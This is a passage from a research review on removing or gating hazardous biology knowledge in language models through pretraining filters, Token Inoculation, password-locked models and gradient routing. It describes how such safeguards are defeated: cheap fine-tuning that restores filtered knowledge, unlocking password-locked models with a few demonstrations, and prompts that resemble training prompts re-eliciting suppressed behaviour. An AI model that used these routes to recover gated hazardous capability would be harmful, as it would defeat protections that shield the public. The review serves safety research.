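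Chen and colleagues report a 33 per cent reduction in the model's margin above guessing: $(33.7 - 30.8)/(33.7 - 25) \approx 0.33$. The score itself fell by 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the same filter would do to a model capable of giving serious help. It does suggest that a filter can spare ordinary chemistry and biology but still leave much of the hazardous knowledge in place.

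O'Brien and colleagues removed far more text and got a larger effect, but their filtered models did worse on multiple-choice questions than models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. On the version without answer options, the filtered models did slightly better. Clues in the options may explain the difference.

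Their reassuring results on harmless knowledge also have a gap, because their school and college biology questions leave out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP. Leaving them out was sensible if the aim was to separate harmless from hazardous knowledge. But unlearning did some of its worst damage in virology, and a vaccine researcher would notice a loss there first. A filter that discards about one document in twelve for containing words such as "pathogen" probably removes a good deal of ordinary virology.

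### Removing words instead of documents

Part of this loss comes from having to keep or discard whole documents. An article about indoor farming may mention *E. coli* in one sentence, and a medical article usually contains many sentences that have nothing to do with medicine. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half the text in those documents was medical. About 77 per cent of all documents contained some medical words, so many of the documents a filter would keep also contained medical text.

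They therefore filtered single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts one at a time. In ordinary training, the loss adds up how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Token filtering multiplies each term by a switch:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct token. The switch $m_t$ is 0 if the classifier labels the token medical and 1 otherwise. When $m_t$ is 0, the model isn't trained to predict that token, but it may still learn something from it because the token remains in the context for later predictions. A stricter version also replaces every medical token with a blank placeholder, which removes it from the context.

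Deciding which tokens are medical requires context, because "virus" can appear in a paper on influenza or a guide to computer security. Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the text on both sides of a word. They built it from small language models trained for this purpose, and it outperformed a larger general-purpose model.

To measure how much a filter removes, they compared computing budgets. Let $C_f$ be the computing used to train a filtered model, and $C_b$ the amount with which an unfiltered model would learn to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

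$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 and the stricter form of token filtering more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the token-filtered model on medicine. Tests of different thresholds on models with 521 million weights showed that token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge, so its larger effect didn't come simply from removing more text. The filtered models often answered everyday health questions with fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", but they could still learn to refuse such questions.

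The filter was only about a tenth as effective when it started 40 per cent of the way through training as when it ran from the beginning. Cleaning only the later data is therefore a poor way for a developer to save money.

Both kinds of filter look for text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at something dangerous, and the two overlap only partly. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, tested a more direct approach. The experiment fine-tuned one of O'Brien's filtered models on mostly hazardous biology and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on that subject. Retraining without the 10 per cent most influential tokens raised the loss on the hazardous test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when the same share was removed at random. The result is promising,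 but random removal is an easier comparison to beat than a topic classifier would have been.

### Why missing knowledge takes longer to restore

To restore an unlearned model, fine-tuning mainly has to undo whatever blocks the facts the model still holds. A model trained on filtered data doesn't hold those facts, so fine-tuning has to teach them, which takes text that contains them and enough training for the model to learn them.

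O'Brien and colleagues saw this difference when they fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models learned nothing relevant. When they fine-tuned on biology papers from the forget set instead, the filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern in medicine. A model unlearned with RMU started much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

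The size of the advantage varies greatly with the filtering method, however. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU. The ratio was 3 when medical tokens were skipped in the loss and 13 when they were replaced.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could get more resistance by using the discarded documents instead of just leaving them out. Their method trains a model on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one suppression step, which is gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights:

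| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Rise in loss on biology questions before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression made the dangerous knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as document filtering alone did, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering did. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3-fold at 113 million weights. Suppression uses gradient ascent, which can destroy a finished model, as it did in the unlearning experiments. Here, ordinary training continued between the suppression steps and presumably repaired much of the damage.

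Teaching false facts was less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI rewrite hazardous papers with errors and mixed the altered papers into the last part of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the altered papers often raised the model's scores on hazardous biology. Even with errors, the papers may have made the model more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

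The amounts of text in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment are tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is 0.010 per cent of the suppressed model's pretraining data. These amounts are not directly comparable with O'Brien's 305 million tokens, because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by learning their style and vocabulary, which probably takes less text than learning enough facts to answer expert questions.

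Fine-tuning on even 305 million tokens is inexpensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs takes close to ten hours on a single high-end processor, which costs about $50. It estimates that reversing the filter would cost under $100 for an attacker who already has a suitable collection of text and knows how to fine-tune a model. In models trained on biological sequences, the paper's own experiments and Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also found that filtered knowledge was easy to restore. Filtering is therefore a bigger obstacle for someone who lacks the data or the skill than for someone who lacks only money.

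In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned O'Brien's models under a different set-up. After 293 steps, the filtered model answered 69.3 per cent of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9 per cent. On questions held back from training, the filtered model scored 54.0 per cent, up from 45.3 under the usual set-up but still below the unfiltered model's 60.0. They also proved that the absence of information from a model's weights can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, because the speed also depends on how the weights respond to training.

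This weakens the case for filtering without overturning it. The runs were much shorter than O'Brien's, with only three for each set-up. But much of the resistance in the original experiment may have come from how the researchers fine-tuned the models, and an attacker could fine-tune them differently. The 10,000 steps are better understood as what one kind of attack needed than as a minimum for all attacks.

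### Knowledge from the prompt or a search

A filtered model can get missing facts from text in its context, without any change to its weights. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) states the general rule that a model can't produce information absent from its pretraining unless later training or the context supplies it. Supplying it in context is easier, because a user can paste a paper into the prompt, and a model with a search tool can find the paper on its own.

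O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped by stopping the model from using the abstract, even when it contained the answer. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage in the prompt.

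"Deep Ignorance" argues that the extra danger from giving a filtered model a search tool may be limited, since anyone with a tool that finds the answer could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project, where the difficulty lies in knowing which papers matter, how they fit together and what to do when a step fails. A model that can search for and read dozens of papers may help with this even if dangerous material was left out of its training data. The paper's test used short passages that contained the answer, so it doesn't measure this kind of help.

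The same weakness could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers only when a trusted user is logged in. For this to work well, the developer would need to keep untrusted users away from other sources of the same papers, including open web search.

### Knowledge a model could work out

A capable model might also infer missing facts from what it still knows. Scientists worked out the dangerous facts from more basic ones, and a model still learns much of that basic knowledge if the filter leaves general biology and chemistry in the training data.

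So far, experiments show no sign that larger models infer the missing material, which should make filtering less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford's filters instead became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models of up to 3 billion. However, these models are far smaller than the leading ones and weren't built to reason through long problems. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from a few stray examples or search results.

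They also see an advantage in forcing a model to work things out. A model that has to reason at length about a dangerous subject may write down much of that reasoning, which gives a classifier more evidence for blocking the request. This helps only while the model reasons in writing and the developer can read it, so it doesn't help with a downloaded model, whose reasoning only the user sees.

### Mistakes in sorting the data

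Any filter misses some documents, and models can learn from surprisingly little text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on pages selected to be in English, but it still learned some French from occasional French phrases in them. Rathi and Radford cite this to explain why a few hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless documents could matter.

The researchers measured the effect of labelling mistakes by deliberately flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less when the rate was already high. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and the reference labels also contained errors.

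A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. This removes a lot of harmless text but an even larger share of the hazardous text, and a big enough model can learn the harmless subject from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better with larger models, although the most aggressive filters still lowered performance in every area. The approach works better for a subject with plenty of text, such as general biology, than for a narrow specialty with only a few hundred important papers.

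A classifier's mistakes can matter more when training suppresses flagged documents than when it only leaves them out. Glarou and Jaggi note that if their classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the model may both fail to learn from it and be trained against its contents. If the classifier misses a medical document, that document stays in the ordinary training data, and suppression can counter it only if the effect spreads from the documents used for suppression.

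Good labels may also become harder to get. Rathi and Radford relied on AI annotators far more capable than the small models they trained. A company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, and human experts can check only a small sample of it.

### When the definition changes

Developers who filter training data must decide what counts as dangerous before training starts, but that judgment may change later. A new laboratory technique can make a harmless-looking paper relevant to weapons, or a developer may discover that the filter removed something vaccine researchers need.

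The second problem is easier to fix. A developer can continue training on the text it removed. Rathi and Radford suggest doing this for approved users and expect it to be reasonably efficient, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. If the definition widens, however, the model has already been trained on text that now counts as dangerous. The developer has to pretrain again without that text, or rely on unlearning or access controls.

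Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. Offering versions with and without virology would take two training runs, which would be prohibitively expensive for a leading model. The paper instead proposes GRAM, a method that needs only one run. In the paper's experiments, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did.

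The power to decide what counts as dangerous is also a concern. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* argues that filters designed to remove weapons knowledge can also remove information that a government or company doesn't want people to have. When a model refuses a request, the user at least learns that the subject is off limits, but a filtered model may just seem to lack the information, and someone outside the company can't easily tell whether it was left out deliberately.

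### Which developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Maiwald and colleagues describe such filtering in October 2026 as widely used in released models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o.

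These statements are hard to evaluate. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed disclosures from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep pretraining details private because of competition and copyright risks. Chen and colleagues have since published more about Anthropic's method, but they didn't report the share of data removed or any test of fine-tuning, so outsiders can't tell how much protection a filter like theirs would give.

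## Keeping the knowledge and tying it to a hidden token

A developer can let a model learn dangerous material, rather than filtering it out, and then train the model to use that knowledge only when a particular marker is in the input. Access to the knowledge then depends on who controls the marker.

### Passwords and keys

Researchers first built such models to test safety evaluations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They wanted to know whether an auditor without the password could still bring out the hidden ability, and found that fine-tuning usually worked. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance.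 Unlocking one ability could also unlock others, even those behind a different password.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, turned the password into an access control. Their key is a string of ten random tokens, which approved users put in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). In a test with medical knowledge, their version of Llama-3-8B chose correctly between answering and refusing 99.8 per cent of the time, and none of the 30 wrong keys they tried worked. But there is only one fixed key, so a single leak would let anyone unlock the model. The harmless questions in the medical test were also unrelated to medicine, so the test couldn't show whether the model would refuse harmless questions close to the protected subject, as many safeguards do.

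### How Token Inoculation works

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, designed a method called Token Inoculation for subjects where harmless and hazardous questions overlap. It builds on inoculation prompting, which *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) illustrates with a toy case. Every answer in a training set is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer puts the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and leaves it out when people use the model. The trained model then answers in English, in capitals, because it has tied the Spanish to the instruction.

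Token Inoculation replaces the instruction with a special token, a new entry in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text doesn't contain. The aim is to tie hazardous answers to this token.

The researchers first need to decide which sentences are hazardous. They matched sentences from the WMDP biology forget set against two lists of keywords. One list has terms from laboratory work on organisms, such as "plasmid", "CRISPR" and "gain-of-function". The other has terms from medicine and public health, such as "patient", "mortality" and "outbreak". They sampled 1,000 sentences that matched only the laboratory list and 1,000 that matched only the clinical list, then used a small language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The hazard axis is the direction from the average clinical sentence to the average laboratory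 sentence, and a sentence's hazard score measures how closely its embedding points that way:

$$a = \frac{\mu_{\text{lab}} - \mu_{\text{clin}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{lab}} - \mu_{\text{clin}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{e(x) \cdot a}{\lVert e(x) \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{lab}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clin}}$ are the two average embeddings, $a$ is the axis, $e(x)$ is the embedding of sentence $x$, and the score $s(x)$ lies between −1 and 1.

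The researchers put the special token directly before every sentence that scores above 0.15, which is 40.5 per cent of the sentences. They then continue training a finished model on 5,000 documents from the forget set, with the tokens in place, and 10,000 documents of Wikipedia text. They leave the token out of the loss, so the model never learns to write it.

The marks are only a rough guide to danger. In one printed example, a passage about Epstein–Barr virus, the sentence explaining which immune cells control the infection is marked, while a nearby sentence about patients with a genetic mutation is not. The marked sentence just reads more like laboratory science, and would be of little use to a weapon maker.

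The model is then fine-tuned on 2,000 multiple-choice questions that an AI wrote from the forget set, all with hazard scores of at least 0.15. It learns to give the correct, hazardous answer when the token comes directly before the answer. For 500 of the same questions, it also learns to refuse when the token is missing. Another 7,089 examples of general chat, common-sense questions and school science help preserve its ordinary behaviour.

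When the public uses the model, the company leaves the token out, and the model should refuse hazardous questions. To unlock the knowledge, the company's software writes the token at the start of the model's answer, where users can't write. Users therefore never hold a key that could leak, which is an advantage over SudoLM.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Lee, Han and Yun compared the method with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and with plain refusal training, which uses the same kind of refusals but no hazardous answers. These are the averages of three runs on Qwen2.5-14B:

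| Method | Hazardous biology (WMDP, %) | MMLU average (%) | Safety-utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.2 | 79.7 | not applicable |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.69 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 0.42 |

The MMLU average covers biology, virology and the subjects outside science and engineering. Plain refusal training suppressed the hazardous answers most, but also cut the model's score on these harmless subjects by two-fifths. Adding the hazardous answers to the training data, with the token, prevented most of that loss.

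The safety-utility score in the last column combines two fractions. Safety is the share of the original accuracy on hazardous questions that has gone, and utility is the share of the original accuracy on MMLU virology that remains. Token Inoculation lowered virology accuracy from 53.6 to 48.2 per cent, so

$$\text{safety} = 1 - \frac{17.9}{79.2} \approx 0.77, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{48.2}{53.6} \approx 0.90$$

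and the score is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either fraction is low:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.774 \times 0.899}{0.774 + 0.899} \approx 0.83$$

RMU's score of 0.69 implies that it kept only about two-thirds of the original virology accuracy, even though its MMLU average is almost as good as Token Inoculation's. The score favours refusing over guessing, since a model that only guessed would have a safety of at most 0.68, while one that refused everything would reach 1. But this doesn't explain Token Inoculation's lead over RMU, because most of the gap between them is in virology.

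Token Inoculation's lead over plain refusal training is less certain. Refusal training's three runs averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and it scored 0.64 in a separate comparison in the same paper. On another model, Phi-4-14B, it scored 0.76, close to Token Inoculation's 0.79.

Token Inoculation had the highest score on all five models in the comparison, but it lowered some models' MMLU averages more than others. Qwen2.5-14B lost 7 per cent of its average, while Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, each lost about 22 per cent. RMU preserved more of the smallest model's MMLU average but left more hazardous knowledge accessible.

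The researchers adapted the method to computer security with new keyword lists, and it again gave a better trade-off than the other methods. They had to add nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data, because ordinary security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise have refused too many harmless questions.

### When the model has to write the answer

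Lee, Han and Yun also removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. One AI judge decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. Three AI judges also looked for actionable detail, such as procedures or quantities that could help someone produce a biological hazard, and an answer counted as actionable if any of the three flagged it. The results are percentages of answers, from a single run of each method:

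| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: actionable | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| Plain refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |

The RMU model almost never refused. It usually gave wrong answers, some of which still contained actionable detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were the most dangerous, the judges flagged 38.7 per cent of the RMU model's answers and 8.5 per cent of the Token Inoculation model's. The judges didn't see the correct answers, so some of the flagged detail may have been false and useless to an attacker. Even so, a developer would probably prefer a model that refuses to one that invents a procedure that might be partly right.

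The model trained with Token Inoculation still refused 30.1 per cent of the virology questions, or about 50 out of 166. Its share of correct answers fell by less than five percentage points because the original model had answered most of these questions wrongly. The safety-utility score for this test, 0.87, is based only on correct answers, so refusing a question that the original model would have got wrong does not lower the score. A virologist would still find it hard to work with a tool that refuses almost a third of ordinary questions in the field.

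Approved users would avoid this problem. In a multiple-choice test with the token in place, the Qwen model refused none of the virology questions and matched the original model's accuracy on them. It also answered 80.4 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than the original. The over-refusal therefore affects people without approval, including those doing legitimate work who haven't applied for it.

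### Whether knowing the hazard makes refusal more precise

Lee, Han and Yun conclude more broadly from their results that the better a model knows the dangerous material, the more precisely it refuses. A model that learns only to refuse may react to surface features, such as the word "virus", that also appear in harmless questions. If it also learns the hazardous answers, it has to represent what the user is asking for, and it can base its refusals on that representation.

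The model's activations fit this explanation. The researchers looked at them just before each answer and found a direction that ran from typical virology questions to typical hazardous ones, with a large overlap between the two groups in the middle. Plain refusal training put the boundary between answering and refusing through this overlap, and the model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. With Token Inoculation, the boundary moved to the edge of the hazardous group, and the model refused 33 of them.

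They then tested the claim with a randomised experiment. Starting from one marked model, they ran the fine-tuning 25 times and varied the share of hazardous questions that came with the correct answer, from 30 to 100 per cent in five levels. Everything else in the training recipe stayed the same. For each run, they measured how many hazardous questions the model got right with the token, and how selective its refusals were without it:

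$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

A model that refuses 90 per cent of hazardous questions and 30 per cent of harmless ones has a selectivity of about 0.67. The researchers dropped one run for refusing too few hazardous questions or too many virology questions. Among the other 24 runs, those that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54. This measure compares how the runs rank on the two quantities, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no relationship.

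A correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.8. Squaring 0.54 gives 0.29, so differences in retained knowledge account for less than a third of the variation in the runs' ranking on selectivity.

The design also limits what the correlation can show. The researchers controlled the share of correct answers in the training data, but not how much knowledge each run ended up with. If training simply went better in some runs, that could have improved both knowledge and selectivity. For a version of the experiment with longer written answers, the paper reports that selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with the knowledge that the 15 models retained and 0.52 with the share of correct answers that the researchers had assigned. The second figure is better evidence of cause and effect, but it is only just statistically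 significant (p = 0.045).

Besides reducing the model's knowledge, training answers that are 70 per cent wrong also give it a confusing signal about what the token means, which could make its refusals less selective. The experiment therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that correct answers behind the token lead to more selective refusals than wrong ones do. It can't show how a model that had never learned the subject would behave, because all the runs started from a model that had.

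### Evidence from toxic text

Two earlier studies point the same way, although both are about harmful language and behaviour more than expert knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of models with 1 billion weights on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then reduced the models' toxicity by steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction as it writes. These are toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts about demographic groups:

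| Treatment | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the one that had not, but became much less toxic than it once both were steered. The proposed explanation is that exposure gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so steering could target it with less effect on other things. The benefit shrank when 4chan text made up more than about 10 per cent of the data.

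For weapons knowledge, the same trade would produce a model that contains more of it but refuses more reliably to share it. That is an improvement only as long as the refusals work. A failed safeguard also does less harm with toxicity than with instructions for a pathogen, because toxicity is mostly a manner of speaking and people can easily find abusive text without a model.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering more directly by scoring web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and training a model with 1.7 billion weights only on text that scored 0. After some further training on school mathematics, this model complied with 43.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 per cent for a model trained on everything. Adding rewritten versions of the sensitive text, which kept the information but explained its risks, lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent. Examples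 of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 per cent.

The increase of five percentage points is a warning for developers who expect filtering to make a model behave better. But the filter was very broad, covering everything from harassment to malware, and the test measured only whether the model complied, not whether it had any expertise to offer. A model without knowledge of virology might agree to help with a pathogen and then produce nonsense, which the test would still count as a failure.

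Maini and colleagues also put a warning tag in harmful passages, much as Token Inoculation marks hazardous sentences. After the mathematics training, the model complied with about 8 per cent of harmful requests if the tags had been in the pretraining text, and about 30 per cent if they had appeared only in fine-tuning. Token Inoculation might therefore work better if the marks were there from the start of training, which Lee, Han and Yun haven't yet tried.

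### Evidence from filtered models

The main evidence against the idea that refusal depends on knowledge comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained their medically filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training text had blanks in place of medical words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

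The filtering method made a big difference. A model given the medical words but not trained to predict them refused slightly less often than the model trained on unfiltered text. The model trained with medical documents removed entirely did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the successful model had an easy task because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and nearly all the unfamiliar ones were medical. Their follow-up test supports this. The filtered models' activations separated medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model's, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

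The two sets of results are compatible, because Rathi and Radford's models had to distinguish medicine from everything else, while Lee, Han and Yun's had to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary virology. A model can probably refuse a whole field without knowing much about it. Refusing only the dangerous part is harder, and knowledge of the field may well help, as Barez and colleagues' warning about unlearned models also suggests. Neither team ran the decisive experiment, which would be to train a model that had never learned hazardous virology to refuse hazardous questions, then measure how many ordinary virology questions it also refused. For now, the case for keeping dangerous knowledge to improve refusals is plausible for narrow boundaries but weak for broad ones.

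### Whether any fixed pattern would do

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) raise a different objection, that part of the effect of inoculation prompting may not depend on what the prompt means. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model may tie everything it learns to that sentence. Removing the sentence would then weaken all the learned behaviour, including the behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

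Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven published experiments, replacing the inoculation prompt with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey. In some experiments, the irrelevant sentence produced much of the effect, and occasionally all of it. When they reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of times so that no fixed pattern remained, the wanted behaviour usually recovered, but the unwanted behaviour often came back too. They don't think this invalidates the earlier results, and they believe that when inoculation prompts work well, it is mainly because of their meaning. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this view, since prompts that described the unwanted behaviour reduced it more than placebo prompts did.

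The objection is less serious for an access control, because the developer wants the hazardous answers to depend on a fixed pattern, and a meaningless token would be fine if it achieved that. But if the token is only a fixed pattern, marking 40 per cent of the sentences in a collection of biology papers is wasted effort, and the explanation in terms of knowledge is less convincing.

Lee, Han and Yun checked this with a version that skipped the marking and introduced the token only in fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-14B, the results were:

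| Version | Hazardous biology (%) | Virology (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 53.6 |
| Token in fine-tuning only | 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Marking and fine-tuning | 17.9 | 48.2 |

The full method lowered the hazardous score by 61 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone accounted for 42 of those points and marking for the other 19, though marking also lowered the virology score by about two points. Marking made the results more consistent between runs, particularly on the model with 7 billion weights.

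Marking also changed the token's effect inside the model. In both versions, adding the token made words of refusal such as "Sorry" or "Cannot" less likely, but it made words such as "virus" more likely only after marking, so marking had apparently tied the token to a particular subject.

This control shows that marking has some effect, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of meaning and repetition, because the marked model had also seen the token many more times. Putting the token in front of randomly chosen sentences would be a sharper test. The researchers came closest to this when they lowered the threshold until 86 per cent of sentences had a mark, which gave worse results than marking 40.5 per cent. That suggests the choice of sentences matters.

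### How firmly the gate stays shut

A user who learns the token might type it into a question. When Lee, Han and Yun tested this, the Qwen model refused 88.8 per cent of hazardous questions, up from 86.3 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly everything, including 99 per cent of questions on subjects outside science and engineering. The token apparently unlocks the knowledge only in the position where it appeared during fine-tuning.

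This is the simplest attempt a user could make, and a much weaker test than the 1,500 rounds of automated search that Dang and colleagues ran against unlearned models. Research on inoculation prompting gives some reason to expect leaks. *Inoculation Prompting* found that the unwanted behaviour remained in the model and that prompts similar to the original instruction could easily bring it back. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), an unwanted persona never appeared without a system prompt, but appeared in 90 per cent of cases with the training prompt and returned with slight paraphrases of that prompt.

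A token with no synonyms might avoid this problem. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried one on a model with 120 billion weights. They first trained the model on documents describing a special context, named by a new token, in which AI systems may behave unsafely. They then taught it to give risky advice in that context. Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But the model misbehaved more when prompts resembled the training prompts, even without the token. The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

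*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible reason. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts brought back a suppressed behaviour most strongly when they produced activations similar to those in training. Similarity in wording was a poorer predictor. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, keeping the token secret or blocking it in users' messages won't be enough, because a prompt without the token could have a similar effect. All of these experiments concern behaviour such as giving bad advice, and expert knowledge may be harder to bring out by accident. Still, a developer should search for such prompts before relying on the gate.

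Token Inoculation also offers no protection against anyone who has the weights, because they can supply the token themselves. Lee, Han and Yun designed it only for models that stay on the company's servers. Even there, offering fine-tuning as a service would be risky, because Greenblatt and colleagues needed only a few fine-tuning examples to unlock their password-locked models.

The boundary is hard to set and hard to move. It depends on the two keyword lists and one threshold. Marking 40.5 per cent of sentences worked best for multiple-choice questions, and about 64.5 per cent for written answers. Marking too few left more hazardous knowledge open to everyone, while marking too many damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. A company that changed its mind about what counts as hazardous would have to mark the text again and retrain the model. Because a single token covers the whole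 subject, a vaccine researcher approved for one kind of hazardous biology gets access to all the others.

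## Storing the knowledge in removable parts of the model

A developer who wants to grant access to one restricted subject at a time can train the model to store each subject in its own part of the network. Most users then get the model without those parts, and approved users get the parts they need. Ordinary training spreads each fact over many weights, so the developer has to control where in the network the model learns each subject.

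### Routing what the model learns

To decide how to change the weights, the training procedure works backwards through the layers and computes the gradient, which records how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking parts of this backward step, with different blocks for different text. Let $g(v)$ be the learning signal that reaches a number $v$ inside the network, and let $u$ run over the later numbers that depend directly on $v$. Then

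$$g(v) = \sum_{u} \alpha_{v,u}(x)\; g(u)\; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

In ordinary training, every $\alpha$ is 1. For a text $x$ about viruses, the developer can set $\alpha$ to 0 on chosen connections, so no learning signal passes back through them. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, but training on the text updates only some of them.

A small experiment showed that the effect spreads beyond the routed text. Whenever the next word was "California", Cloud and colleagues let the learning signal through only one of the many numbers that the middle layers pass along. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also tied to that number, although the researchers had not routed those words. Raising the number by hand made the model write about California.

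Routing some text on a subject trains the chosen weights to represent features that also help predict related text that nobody routed. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If this explanation is right, routing should work better than filtering when the developer has missed some dangerous documents.

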